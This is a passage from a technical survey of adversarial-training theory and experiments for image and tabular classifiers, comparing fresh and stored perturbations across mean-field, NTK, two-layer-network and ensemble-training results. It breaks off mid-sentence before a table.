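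In 2023 Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, in *Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective*, removed the perturbation from the equations altogether. Mean-field theory describes a wide random network through a few averages, such as the variance of its weights. The loss that Kumano and colleagues analyse adds to the ordinary loss a term for the largest change in the output that a perturbation can cause. They show that this term has an upper bound that depends on the weights only through their variance, and they replace the term with the bound. For networks without shortcut connections, the variance then falls linearly early in training:

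$$\sigma_w^2(t)=\Big(1-\frac{c\,\varepsilon\,t}{N}\Big)\,\sigma_w^2(0),$$

where $N$ is the width and $c$ depends on the norms, the depth and the initial variance.

In ten-layer networks on MNIST, the measured variance followed this line. Over 2,000 steps it changed by only about a thousandth from a starting value of 2, and by less in the wider network. But small changes accumulate over many layers. With 20 layers and a budget of 0.3, a network of width 256 could not fit the training data adversarially, while one of width 512 could. Shortcut connections, which let signals skip layers, removed this problem in the theory.

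The analysis assumes that the weights remain independent and Gaussian, so it covers only the beginning of training. Kumano and colleagues found that some of its predictions diverge from the measurements later. The analysis therefore can't be used to test degeneration, but it does show an effect on the weights that disappears at infinite width, since the decline is proportional to $1/N$.

### How the kernel changes in real networks

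The closed form assumes that the kernel keeps its initial value. Loo, Hasani and colleagues measured how the kernel changes during training in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training* (2022). They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer network with shortcut connections, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 100 epochs and repeatedly computed its kernel on 500 training images. The kernel changed rapidly at first and was close to its final form within about 30 epochs. Adversarial training led to a different final kernel from ordinary training. When they switched from ordinary to adversarial training after 50 epochs, the kernel changed again, but much less than at the start.

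Loo and colleagues also froze the kernel at different points and ran adversarial training on the resulting linear model. They subtracted the original network's output so the predictions depended only on the kernel. They still computed fresh perturbations and used the perturbed inputs to compute the weight gradients. The CIFAR-10 accuracies with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $4/255$ were as follows.

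| Kernel used for adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Not frozen (ordinary adversarial training) | 81.6% | 51.8% |
| Frozen at initialisation | 10.5% | 6.3% |
| Frozen after ordinary training | 84.9% | 76.2% |
| Frozen after adversarial training | 81.2% | 57.5% |

The model learned almost nothing from adversarial training on the initial kernel, which is the one NTK theory uses. A linear model can perform well in this setting, but only after the network has learned a useful kernel. A stronger attack than PGD might lower the 76.2% figure considerably. PGD was designed for ordinary networks, and Loo and colleagues point out that nobody has shown it to be a reliable test of linearised ones.

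Another of their experiments suggests that robustness is more sensitive to the kernel than clean accuracy is. They trained a network adversarially for 10 epochs and then continued on clean images. Accuracy under PGD reached 62.1% with the kernel frozen, but 45.0% when they let the kernel change and used a very low learning rate. Clean accuracy was about the same in both cases. The kernel changed by only 0.014, measured as one minus the cosine similarity between the old and new kernel matrices. Some of the gap may again reflect how well PGD works on linearised networks. But if the gap is real, an approximation that predicts clean accuracy well can still predict robustness badly.

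These measurements don't rule out degeneration late in training, when the kernel has almost stopped changing and a linear model is more realistic. But if the network forgot the attack completely in this phase, it would approach a different endpoint, an ordinary fit on a kernel that adversarial training had already shaped. Loo and colleagues tested such fits by training on clean images with the final adversarial kernel. Accuracy under PGD was 55.5%, slightly higher than the adversarially trained network's 51.8%.

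## Two-layer networks: fresh perturbations whose directions can be predicted

When Loo and colleagues froze the kernel at initialisation, adversarial training on it learned almost nothing. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) prove in *Feature Purification* that, for one kind of data, kernel models of polynomial size built on the initial weights do no better than guessing under very small $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, however they are trained. On the same data, a two-layer network that can change its features becomes robust to much larger perturbations.

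The weights of these two-layer networks move far from their initial values, so linearising around those values no longer works. Theorists instead use data built from known directions, write each weight vector as a combination of those directions, and track the coefficients during training. The perturbation depends on the same coefficients, so theorists can work out its direction without holding it fixed.

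### Small dense components in every neuron

Each input in Allen-Zhu and Li's data combines a few features from a long list:

$$x=\sum_{j=1}^d z_jM_j+\xi.$$

The features $M_j$ are orthogonal unit vectors and $\xi$ is noise. Only about $k$ of the $d$ coefficients $z_j$ are nonzero, with $k$ below $\sqrt d$, and each nonzero coefficient has absolute value at least $1/\sqrt k$. The label is the sign of $\sum_j w^*_jz_j$, where the $w^*_j$ all have similar sizes, so every feature affects the label about equally.

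A linear classifier that computes this sum is fragile. A perturbation of length about $1/\sqrt d$, spread over all the features, can change its sign. A robust classifier has to ignore small coefficients, and the network can do so because its neurons have a threshold $b$:

$$f(x)=\sum_i\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x-b)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-w_i\cdot x-b)\big].$$

If every neuron pointed along a single feature and $b$ were about half the smallest nonzero coefficient, the network would be robust to perturbations much shorter than $1/\sqrt k$.

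Standard training comes close to this solution. Up to scaling, many of the trained neurons have the form

$$w_i\approx M_j+\Theta\!\big(\tfrac kd\big)\sum_{j'\neq j}w^*_{j'}M_{j'}.$$

Allen-Zhu and Li call the sum on the right a dense mixture, because it contains a little of every other feature. The random initial weights determine which single feature a neuron learns, but they have almost no influence on the mixture, which comes from the gradient. The product $y\sum_jw^*_jz_j$ is never negative, so the direction $Mw^*=\sum_jw^*_jM_j$ agrees with the label on every example. Each update therefore adds a little of this direction to the neurons, even if they start out as pure features.

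An example with $d=10{,}000$ and $k=25$, ignoring constants, shows why the mixture matters only under attack. A clean input contains only 25 features, so the mixture changes a neuron's response by about $k/d=0.0025$. A perturbation of length 0.2 along the mixture changes it by $0.2\,k/\sqrt d=0.05$, 20 times as much. The perturbation also shifts all of the roughly 25 active neurons in the same direction, for a total of 1.25. The clean output is about 1, so this shift can reverse the prediction.

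The attack in their theorem is

$$\delta=-y\,\varepsilon\,\frac{Mw^*}{\|Mw^*\|}.$$

The formula does not include the network's weights. Once standard training has run long enough for the network to classify clean data well, this perturbation reduces its accuracy to nearly zero. Training longer doesn't help, even with unlimited data. The same perturbation works on networks trained from different initial weights, which may explain why adversarial examples often transfer between models.

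### How adversarial training removes the mixture

Allen-Zhu and Li start adversarial training from the clean-trained network and recompute the attack at every update. They prove that, under mild conditions, the network becomes accurate against whichever attack it trains on. If the attack is FGM, the network also becomes robust to *every* $\ell_2$ perturbation within the budget. The total change in the weights is small compared with their norm, because the clean-trained network already contains the pure features and adversarial training only has to remove the mixtures. They call this removal feature purification.

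Allen-Zhu and Li's formulas suggest what a frozen attack would do, although they do not consider one. Suppose we compute FGM at the clean-trained weights and keep the result. The input gradient is the sum of the active neurons' weights. The pure features in these weights point in different directions and add up to a length of about $\sqrt k$, while the mixtures all point the same way and add up to about $k^2/\sqrt d$. For $k=d^{0.36}$, the case they use to present their results, the mixtures dominate when $d$ is large. The stored perturbation is therefore close to the universal direction above, with a sign that depends on the label.

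At first, this perturbation would shrink the mixtures just as the fresh one does. The two should begin to differ in effect when the mixtures reach zero. In the numerical example, the projection of a clean input on the unit vector along $Mw^*$, multiplied by the label, is about 0.01. The stored perturbation lowers it to about $-0.19$, so a mixture with the opposite sign fits the altered data better. Training would therefore push the weights past zero until the loss on the altered examples is small or the penalty on the weights stops it. A fresh attack would lose its dense part as the mixtures vanish, and would reverse if they changed sign.

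The theorem is consistent with this. Its definition of an attack allows a function that ignores the current network, so a stored perturbation counts as an attack. The network then becomes accurate under that one perturbation. The guarantee against all perturbations requires a good attack, such as FGM on the current weights.

Freezing the attack at the *random* initial weights would fail sooner, because the attack would point in an essentially random direction, almost at right angles to $Mw^*$, and the mixtures would build up as in standard training. Allen-Zhu and Li expect adversarial training with fresh perturbations, started from random weights, to avoid the mixtures from the beginning, but their proof covers only training that starts from clean-trained weights.

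Their experiments on CIFAR-10 agree with the idea that adversarial training changes the weights only slightly. They trained a ResNet-34 to more than 80% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, then continued with adversarial training until it had more than 65% clean and 42% robust accuracy. After each stage, the weights had little in common with the initial ones, but most neurons kept nearly the same direction from the first stage to the second.

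*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports a more drastic change, in which adversarially trained models drop non-robust features altogether. It hypothesizes but does not prove that this happens because an attack on such a feature raises the loss directly and the feature also interferes with others. The two findings need not conflict, because every pure feature in Allen-Zhu and Li's data is both useful and robust, so there is no reason for the network to drop any.

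### Robust and non-robust features in patch data

Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, study data in which each class has one feature of each kind. An input consists of several patches, as an image does. In an input of class $y$, each patch is either

$$\alpha_p\,u_y+\xi_p\qquad\text{or}\qquad\beta_p\,v_y+\xi_p,$$

where $u_y$ is the robust feature, $v_y$ is the non-robust one and $\xi_p$ is noise. All the features are orthogonal. Robust patches are strong but rare, like the ears of a cat, and non-robust patches are weak but common, like the texture of its fur. The $\ell_\infty$ budget satisfies $\alpha_p\gg\varepsilon\gtrsim\beta_p$, so an attacker can cancel a non-robust patch but not a robust one.

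The network has one output per class. Each output adds up the responses of its neurons to all the patches, and for small inputs the response is a power $z^q$ with $q\ge3$, or zero if $z$ is negative. During training, the weight vector of neuron $r$ for class $i$ stays close to

$$w_{i,r}\approx A_{i,r}\,u_i+B_{i,r}\,v_i,$$

so we can describe learning by the two coefficients $A$ and $B$.

In standard training with small weights, $A$ grows at a rate proportional to $A^{q-1}\sum_p\alpha_p^q$ and $B$ at a rate proportional to $B^{q-1}\sum_p\beta_p^q$. Li and Li assume that the second sum is much larger. In their simulation, each input has one robust patch of strength 2 and 15 non-robust patches of strength 1, with $q=3$, so the sums are 8 and 15. Each coefficient grows faster as it gets larger, so even a moderate lead soon widens. $B$ grows large enough to fit the data while $A$ is still small,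 and the gradient of the loss is then small.

By the theorem for standard training, the network ends up with nearly perfect clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy. The attack in the proof cancels $v_y$ and adds the non-robust feature of another class, so it does not depend on the trained weights either.

Adversarial training changes the patch before the weights see it. The attack takes one gradient step of size $\tilde\eta$ to lower the output for the correct class, then clips the result to the budget. On a non-robust patch $\beta_pv_y$, neuron $s$ contributes to the input gradient in proportion to $B_s^{q-1}$ times its weight vector. The part of that vector along $v_y$ is $B_s$, which gives $B_s^q$. The attack therefore removes the fraction

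$$\min\Big\{\frac{\varepsilon}{\beta_p},\ \tilde\Theta(\tilde\eta)\sum_sB_s^q\Big\}$$

of the patch's strength, and $B$ then grows in proportion to the $q$-th power of what is left:

$$B\leftarrow B+\Theta(\eta)\,B^{q-1}\,\mathbb E\sum_p\beta_p^q\Big(1-\min\Big\{\frac{\varepsilon}{\beta_p},\ \tilde\Theta(\tilde\eta)\sum_sB_s^q\Big\}\Big)^{q}.$$

$B$ stops growing once the fraction reaches 1. The update for $A$ has the same form, with $\alpha_p$ in place of $\beta_p$, but its fraction is at most $\varepsilon/\alpha_p$, which is well below 1. $A$ therefore keeps growing and eventually overtakes $B$.

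The simulation uses $\tilde\eta=1000$ and $\varepsilon=1.2$. If a single neuron carried the non-robust feature, the attack would remove an eighth of each patch at $B=0.05$ and all of it at $B=0.1$. The attack can remove at most 1.2 from the robust patch, which leaves a strength of at least 0.8.

Li and Li prove that adversarial training from random weights produces a network that withstands every perturbation within the budget, on all training inputs and nearly all test inputs. In their simulation, the network first learned mainly non-robust features and reached perfect clean accuracy but zero robust accuracy. Around epoch 150, the non-robust features stopped growing much, and the robust features and robust accuracy began to rise. Similar measurements on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) also showed adversarial training strengthening robust features and suppressing non-robust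 ones. The theory covers only two-layer networks and one-step attacks.

Li and Li do not compare this with a frozen attack, but we can substitute one into the update. The first step would be the same with either attack. But the initial weights are so small that the attack's gradient step hardly changes the input. A rough calculation with the simulation's settings suggests that an attack frozen at initialization would weaken a non-robust patch by only about a tenth. The table gives the sum of the cubed patch strengths that remain after the attack, which sets the growth rate of each coefficient.

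| Perturbation used in training | Robust feature | Non-robust feature |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 15 |
| Attack frozen at the initial weights | about 4 | about 11 |
| Fresh attack, once both features have grown | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fixed shift that cancels the non-robust patches | 8 | 0 |

With the frozen attack, the non-robust feature would still dominate. The two procedures would diverge once $B$ had grown enough for a fresh attack to remove a substantial part of the patch. On a non-robust patch, the perturbation lies along $-v_y$ from the beginning, so mainly its length changes during training. A shift of the right length, chosen in advance, would therefore work very well, but as in the linear game, choosing it requires knowing the non-robust features.

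The early phase of non-robust learning also depends on the kind of attack. A raw gradient step is short when the weights are small, whereas FGSM uses the full budget even then. FGSM should cancel the non-robust patches from the first update onward, so this phase would probably disappear.

### When the training data determine the direction

Both of these analyses build the attack direction from the features that generate the data. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) instead constructs one attack direction from the training examples alone and proves that it works on every two-layer ReLU network that standard training may reach.

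Their $m$ training inputs have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly orthogonal, as random vectors in high dimensions usually are. Let

$$S=\sum_{i=1}^m y_ix_i.$$

If both classes make up a constant share of the data and $m$ is not too large, there is a perturbation $z=\tau S$, with $\tau>0$ and length of order $\sqrt{d/m}$, that flips the prediction for every positive training example when subtracted and for every negative one when added. This holds for any width and any initial weights, provided that gradient flow on the exponential or logistic loss reaches a network that classifies all the training data correctly with a total loss below 1.

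The proof uses the KKT conditions for the maximum margin, which the limiting direction of gradient flow satisfies. Under these conditions, each neuron's weight vector is a linear combination of the vectors $y_ix_i$, with nonnegative coefficients if the neuron raises the output and nonpositive coefficients if it lowers the output. The proof needs only the signs of these coefficients, not their values. Because the training inputs are nearly orthogonal, $S$ has a positive inner product with every $y_ix_i$. Moving an input along $-S$ therefore reduces the preactivation of every neuron that raises the output and increases the preactivation of every neuron that lowers it. Both changes lower the output, except at neurons that stay inactive.

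A robust network can exist and still have a smaller normalised margin than a non-robust one. For example, let $d=10{,}000$, and let the training inputs be $\sqrt d$ times each of the $d$ coordinate vectors, with half of them labelled $+1$. One network has a neuron for each input, with a threshold that keeps the neuron inactive on all the others. Flipping its output takes a perturbation of length at least 50. A second network removes the thresholds and halves the weights. It gives the same outputs on the training data with smaller weights, so its normalised margin is larger. But each of its neurons is on the verge of activating at every other input, and a perturbation slightly longer than $\sqrt2\approx1.4$, spread over the inputs of the opposite class, can flip a prediction. A perturbation along the shared direction $S$ needs a length of about 2 to do so.

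The theorem requires a smaller dataset than this example, with at most about $d/3$ inputs if they are exactly orthogonal and about $\sqrt d$, up to a logarithm, if they are random. In experiments with dimensions from 100 to 1,000, Vardi and colleagues used up to $d^{1.5}$ random inputs, well beyond that limit. One perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt d$ still flipped all the examples on the margin, which were at least 92% of the training set. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. Real images form clusters, so the proof applies to them only if the examples on the margin meet its conditions. The proof also covers attacks only on training examples.

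In this result, the fixed direction is a consequence of standard training. It does not follow that training on this fixed perturbation would make the network robust. Vardi and colleagues do not test this, but the coordinate example allows a simple check. Replace each $x_i$ with $x_i-y_iz$. On the clean data, the projection on $S$ times the label is $y_i\,x_i\cdot S=d$. On the altered data it is

$$y_i(x_i-y_iz)\cdot S=d(1-\tau m).$$

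A perturbation just long enough to flip the second network's predictions has $\tau m\approx2$, so this product is about $-d$ for every example. The direction $S$ still predicts the label perfectly on the altered data, but with the opposite sign. A network that learned to use $S$ with this opposite sign would be vulnerable to the reverse perturbation, and a freshly computed attack could switch to it.

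### Noise memorisation and robust overfitting

*On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2025; first posted in 2023) explains how robust overfitting can occur in a network that stays accurate on clean test data. In its analysis, the fresh perturbation is almost always the same one.

Each input has one signal patch, $\alpha y\,w^*$, where $w^*$ is now a unit vector for the true feature. The other patches contain random noise at right angles to $w^*$. The network responds to each patch through an odd power $q$, such as a cube. Up to a constant, the output times the label on a clean input is then

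$$y f(X)=\alpha^qU+V.$$

Here $U$ measures how much of the true feature the network has learned, and $V$ measures how strongly the network responds to this input's noise.

To simplify the analysis, Li and Li allow the training attack to change only the signal patch, and only along $w^*$. If $U$ is positive, the worst perturbation always shrinks the signal as far as the budget allows, to $\alpha(1-\gamma)y\,w^*$, where $\gamma=\varepsilon/\alpha$. Since $\varepsilon<\alpha$, the signal never reverses, and neither does the attack. A perturbation frozen at any such time would give exactly the same updates from then on. (At random initial weights $U$ may be negative, and the worst perturbation would then *strengthen* the signal until $U$ changed sign. The formula in the proof leaves out this case.)

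Training minimises a weighted average of the clean and adversarial losses and goes through three phases:

1. The clean examples drive up the signal weights until $\alpha^qU$ is large enough to classify clean inputs.
2. Signal learning then almost stops. The clean examples have little loss left, and the attacked examples contribute to signal learning only in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^q$, which is tiny.
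3. The attacked examples still have a high loss, and the only other way to reduce it is to increase $V$. The network memorises the noise in each training input until it classifies the attacked versions correctly.

A new input has different noise, so the memorised part doesn't help it. Li and Li prove that the clean test error and the robust training error both go to zero, while the robust test error is at least about one half. In a small simulation, the network's clean and robust accuracy were both 100% on training data, but 98.5% and 17.5% on test data.

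This explanation of robust overfitting differs from Fu and Wang's, in which the attack's effect on a wide network eventually fades. Here the network memorises noise in response to the attack. But the attack budget is so close to the signal strength that at most a fraction of order $1/\sqrt d$ of the signal survives. In the simulation the budget equals the signal strength, so the attack can erase the signal completely and leave the network only noise to learn from, which makes the memorisation unsurprising.

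With a weaker attack, overfitting may do no harm. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) tracks signal and noise through a network with attention, which sets how much weight each patch receives. It bounds both the clean and the robust test error when the perturbation budget is smaller than the signal by a logarithmic factor and there is enough data for the signal-to-noise ratio.

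### Distillation from a robust teacher

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, May 2026) shows that memorisation can also happen when the attack leaves most of the signal intact. In adversarial distillation, a small student network trains on perturbed inputs, with a robust teacher network's probabilities as its targets. Lee and Chung propose a reason why a more robust teacher sometimes produces a less robust student.

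Lee and Chung's data have two robust features, $u$ and $v$. Most training examples contain $u$ in their signal patch, and a few contain $v$ instead. The student cannot represent $v$, because Lee and Chung keep the student's weights orthogonal to $v$ throughout training. They call the examples with $v$ unlearnable.

As in Li and Li's model of noise memorisation, the attack is computed from the current weights but can change only the signal patch along its own direction. For examples with $u$, the attacked patch is always

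$$y(\alpha-\varepsilon)\,u.$$

The attack does not change the student's output on examples with $v$, because the student does not respond to $v$. Freezing the perturbation would therefore make no difference once the student has started to learn $u$. Robust overfitting in both models comes from how the weights respond to an essentially constant perturbation.

Without unlearnable examples, the student learns $u$ under ordinary adversarial training, its responses to noise stay as small as they were at the start, and its robust test error goes to zero. With even a handful of unlearnable examples, the student memorises the noise of at least one, because it can fit them only through their noise. An attacker can then add the memorised pattern to a test input and overpower the signal, so the robust test error is at least about one half, even on test inputs that contain $u$.

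A teacher can prevent or cause this, depending on its confidence. Let $a$ be the student's output on the perturbed input times the label, let $s$ be the probability that the teacher gives to the correct label, and let $\sigma$ be the logistic function, which turns an output into a probability. The derivative of the distillation loss with respect to $a$ is

$$\sigma(a)-s.$$

On an unlearnable example the student's output $a$ starts near zero, so $\sigma(a)\approx\tfrac12$. If the teacher is also uncertain, $s=\tfrac12$ and the derivative of the loss is close to zero. If the teacher recognises $v$ and is confident, $s\approx1$ and the derivative is about $-\tfrac12$, as with ordinary labels, so the student memorises noise. Lee and Chung prove that with an uncertain teacher, the noise responses stay small for longer than the student would take to memorise the noise with a confident teacher.

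Lee and Chung conclude that the failure is intrinsic to the teacher's supervision, since it occurs even when the training attack can't change the noise patches. But this restriction may also contribute to the failure, because training never penalises sensitivity to changes in those patches, and the attacker exploits this sensitivity at test time. If the training attack were unrestricted, fresh perturbations would start to use the memorised patterns as they formed, but perturbations fixed early in training could not, so the two kinds would no longer match.

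Lee and Chung looked for unlearnable CIFAR-10 images by training 60 ResNet-18 models with six robust methods. All 60 misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images. For WRN-34-10, a larger network, the number was 1,559. When they shuffled the labels of ResNet-18's unlearnable images, the network still fitted nearly all of them under attack, and its robust test accuracy declined in the same way as with the correct labels. This suggests that the network had been memorising these images even when their labels were correct.

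They also compared two teachers across five distillation methods. The more confident teacher's students lost an average of 7.2 percentage points of robust accuracy between their best epoch and the last, while the less confident teacher's students lost 0.5. The teachers also differed in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of confidence. Varying the budget provides further evidence. At $2/255$, only 38 images were unlearnable for ResNet-18, and students of four teachers had robust accuracies within 2 points of one another. At $8/255$, their robust accuracies ranged from 41.9% with the most confident teacher to 55.5% with the least confident one.

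## Training on a stored set of adversarial examples

Most of the comparisons so far between stored and fresh perturbations were calculations on small models. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, trained models both ways on real data, and the models trained on stored perturbations did worse than models with no defence. Under attack, a small network had a balanced accuracy of 4.45% when trained on stored perturbations, 62.75% with ordinary training and 74.20% with fresh perturbations.

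Rivas and Frank used the Adult Income records, a census dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Their models were logistic regression and a network with one hidden layer of 64 ReLU neurons. An attack may change six numerical fields, such as age and weekly working hours, but not categories such as occupation. The budget $\varepsilon$ limits the change to each field, measured in standard deviations. Balanced accuracy is the average accuracy across the two classes, so guessing gives 50%.

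To make the stored set, they trained a standard model, froze it, and ran PGD on it to produce ten perturbed copies of the training data. They then trained a new model on the clean data and all ten copies. For comparison, they trained other models on PGD examples computed from the current weights. They tested every finished model with a ten-step PGD attack computed from its own weights.

| Model | Training | Clean | $\varepsilon=0.1$ | $\varepsilon=0.3$ |
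|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | No defence | 76.45% | 73.08% | 64.12% |
| Logistic | Stored perturbations | 69.56% | 54.98% | 29.58% |
| Logistic | Fresh perturbations | 74.02% | 73.28% | 71.88% |
| Network | No defence | 78.27% | 73.77% | 62.75% |
| Network | Stored perturbations | 78.61% | 34.12% | 4.45% |
| Network | Fresh perturbations | 77.53% | 76.61% | 74.20% |

The network trained on the stored set shows no problem on clean data, where its accuracy is slightly higher than that of the other two networks.

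The comparison is limited to one dataset, and Rivas and Frank kept only averages for the stored set, so nobody can check how much its results varied between random seeds. (For the other models at $\varepsilon=0.3$, the standard deviation over three seeds was below half a percentage point.) The two procedures also differ in more than the refresh interval. The stored set includes clean records and is eleven times as large as the original data, so each epoch has eleven times as many weight updates. Rivas and Frank do not state the budget of the stored copies. The fresh training attack took ten steps of 0.01, so it moved each field by at most 0.10, yet the resulting models withstood perturbations three times as large. Random seeds can't explain a 70-point gap, but we can't tell from this experiment how much of it comes from freezing alone.

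### How a model could read the label from the perturbation

One possible explanation is that the stored perturbations reveal the labels. As in the linear game, an attack on a frozen logistic model with weights $w$ shifts the six numerical fields of every record with label $y$ along $-y\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. If PGD has no random start, the ten copies are identical, and the shift depends only on the label. A new model can lower its training loss by learning that a shift along $-\mathrm{sign}(w)$ indicates $y=+1$. An attacker who knows the new model's weights can then shift a positive record along $+\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which moves the model's prediction toward the negative class.

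Such shifts are unusually easy to notice in the Adult data. Most people in the data have no capital gains, so their clean records all have the same value in that field. A standard model presumably treats capital gains as a sign of high income, so the attack would lower the value for high earners and raise it for low earners. In the stored copies, a value just below the common one would then indicate a high earner, and a value just above it a low earner. A network could learn a steep response around the common value and rely on the other fields when a record has exactly that value. Its clean accuracy would not suffer, but a tiny change to the field would be enough to reverse a prediction.

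This fits the network's results, where clean accuracy is intact and an attack of size 0.1 removes 44 points. Logistic regression has a single weight for each field, so it can't respond to the small shifts without also changing its response to real differences in capital gains. It lost about 7 points of clean accuracy, and an attack of size 0.1 removed another 14.6, compared with 3.4 for the undefended logistic model. Training on the stored set apparently made the logistic model more dependent on the fields that an attacker can change.

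Rivas and Frank did not test this explanation. A simple test would be to perturb held-out records with the frozen model and classify them with the model trained on the stored set. If the trained model uses the perturbations to predict labels, it should classify the perturbed records more accurately than clean ones.

### Perturbations as predictive features

There is good evidence that networks can learn from perturbations. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) built a training set in which the perturbations were the only useful information. They chose a target class for each training image, added a small perturbation that made a standard network predict that class, and relabelled the image to match. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". They then trained new networks on these images in the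 ordinary way and tested them on clean images with correct labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, targets from a fixed permutation of the classes | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with its classes merged into a few broad ones. The last row is the most striking, because if every dog image is labelled "cat", a network that relied on the visible features of dogs would learn to call clean dogs cats. The networks still classified 43.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, more than four times the rate expected from guessing. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the perturbations contain non-robust features of the target class and that clean images contain these features too.

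A linear model shows why such small perturbations can outweigh everything else in the images. Let $u$ be the unit vector along a frozen classifier's weights. Give each input $x_i$ a random new label $t_i=\pm1$ and the perturbation $\varepsilon t_iu$. Starting from zero weights, one gradient step on the logistic loss moves a new classifier in the direction

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n t_i(x_i+\varepsilon t_iu)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n t_ix_i+\varepsilon u.$$

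Because the labels are random, the images mostly cancel in the first term, which has length about $R/\sqrt n$ for inputs of typical length $R$. The perturbations add up in the second term. With 50,000 images, the second term is larger once the perturbations are longer than about 0.45% of the input length, and the new classifier then starts to resemble the frozen one.

Later theory covers nonlinear networks. In *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki study a network with one hidden layer trained on mutually orthogonal inputs. They show that even perturbations of a few pixels can contain enough class features for the network to generalise. Under mild conditions, the decision boundary learned from perturbations matches the one learned from ordinary data, except in specific regions. Their *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from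 Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) allows any data distribution but requires the network to be wide. It proves that a classifier trained on mislabelled adversarial examples makes the same predictions as one trained on correctly labelled clean data.

Adversarial training, by contrast, keeps the correct label, so the perturbation points away from the label in the training set. In the linear model, the perturbations contribute $-\varepsilon u$ to the step, and a large enough $\varepsilon$ produces the sign flip of the linear game. Adding one clean copy for every ten perturbed ones, as Rivas and Frank did, only changes $\varepsilon$ to $0.91\,\varepsilon$. Something similar should happen in the patch data of Li and Li, where perturbations against a standard network point along the negative of the non-robust feature.

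The permutation experiment allows a rough prediction for deep networks. With their correct labels restored, its perturbed CIFAR-10 images form a stored set for adversarial training, made with a targeted attack. Restoring the labels only renames the classes, so training should give the same network as before with its outputs renamed. The original network put 43.7% of clean test images in their correct class, and the renaming makes all of these wrong. A network trained on this stored set alone would therefore classify at most 56.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training. Including clean images in the training set should help, because the network can then learn to treat clean and perturbed images differently. That may be why the network in the Adult experiment kept its clean accuracy.

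A perturbation can reveal the label used to compute it. For a network with a single output $f$ and labels $\pm1$, a one-step perturbation without the sign function is $-y$ times a positive multiple of $\nabla_xf(x)$. If these gradients share a common direction across inputs, projecting the perturbation onto that direction reveals $y$. *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* proves that a linear classifier can separate one-step perturbations by label for two-layer networks with random weights and for networks in the NTK setting. In training, though, the model's input is the perturbation added to an image, which makes the label harder to extract than from the perturbation alone.

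A fixed dataset can also make a network *more* robust if it is built from a robust model. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues took an unrelated image and altered it until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network had nearly the same activations for both. New networks trained on the altered images in the ordinary way had good accuracy both on clean images and under attack. When the dataset was built from a standard network instead, the new networks had almost no robustness. As in the linear game, ordinary training on fixed data works if the data no longer contain useful non-robust features. But the altered images are not small perturbations of the originals, and making them required a network already trained on fresh perturbations.

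### Ensemble adversarial training

Several years before these results, *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) used perturbations from frozen models to address a problem with fresh single-step perturbations. A network can lower its loss on fresh single-step perturbations by becoming robust, or by bending its loss surface near each image so that a single gradient step no longer finds a harmful direction. On an undefended Inception v3 image classifier, the single-step attack achieved 19% of the loss that a stronger iterative attack did. This fell to 7% after the classifier was trained on fresh single-step perturbations.

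A network in training can't weaken an attack computed on another network's weights, so Tramèr and colleagues also took perturbations from frozen, pre-trained networks. For each batch, they randomly chose either one of these networks or the current one and used its perturbations on half of the images. They could compute the frozen networks' perturbations once for the whole training set, so the method combines stored and fresh perturbations. For Inception ResNet v2, a larger network, the error rates on ImageNet with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $16/256$ were as follows.

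| Training | Clean images | Single-step attack on its own weights | Worst attack transferred from other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Fresh single-step | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Fresh and from frozen networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

The last column is a black-box test. The attacker does not know the defended network's weights and makes the perturbations on other networks, none of which were used in the training. Training on frozen perturbations clearly helped against these attacks, which included FGSM and PGD. It helped much less in white-box tests, where the attacker uses the defended network's own weights. Tramèr and colleagues report that iterative attacks, and single-step attacks with a random start, succeeded about as often as they did against networks trained only on fresh single-step perturbations. The random-start attack caused an error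 rate of 64.8% on an Inception v3 network trained that way.

Adding a third frozen network to the training of Inception v3 lowered the share of fresh perturbations from a third to a quarter. The worst error under transferred attacks fell only slightly, from 34.0% to 33.4%, but the error under single-step attacks computed from the network's own weights rose from 30.0% to 43.3%.

These results show no collapse like the one on the Adult data. The training sets differ in ways that should make it harder to infer labels from the perturbations. Here the perturbations came from several sources, one of which kept changing, and the attack pushed each image towards the class to which the source network assigned the lowest probability, without using the true label.

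*Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO* (2022) also reports success in a black-box test. A classification layer trained on clean images and on PGD images from a frozen model correctly classified 66% of images under attacks generated on a larger network, compared with 7.7% for the original model.

### Stored examples against a changing adversary

*A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (Wang and Yu, 2019) compared stored and changing perturbations under both kinds of attack. The stored set contained the clean images and perturbed versions of them, made by running three attacks, including PGD, on an undefended network. This version of ensemble training used no fresh perturbations. The changing perturbations came from a second network, trained alongside the classifier to produce harmful perturbations. The table gives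 accuracies under ten-step PGD.

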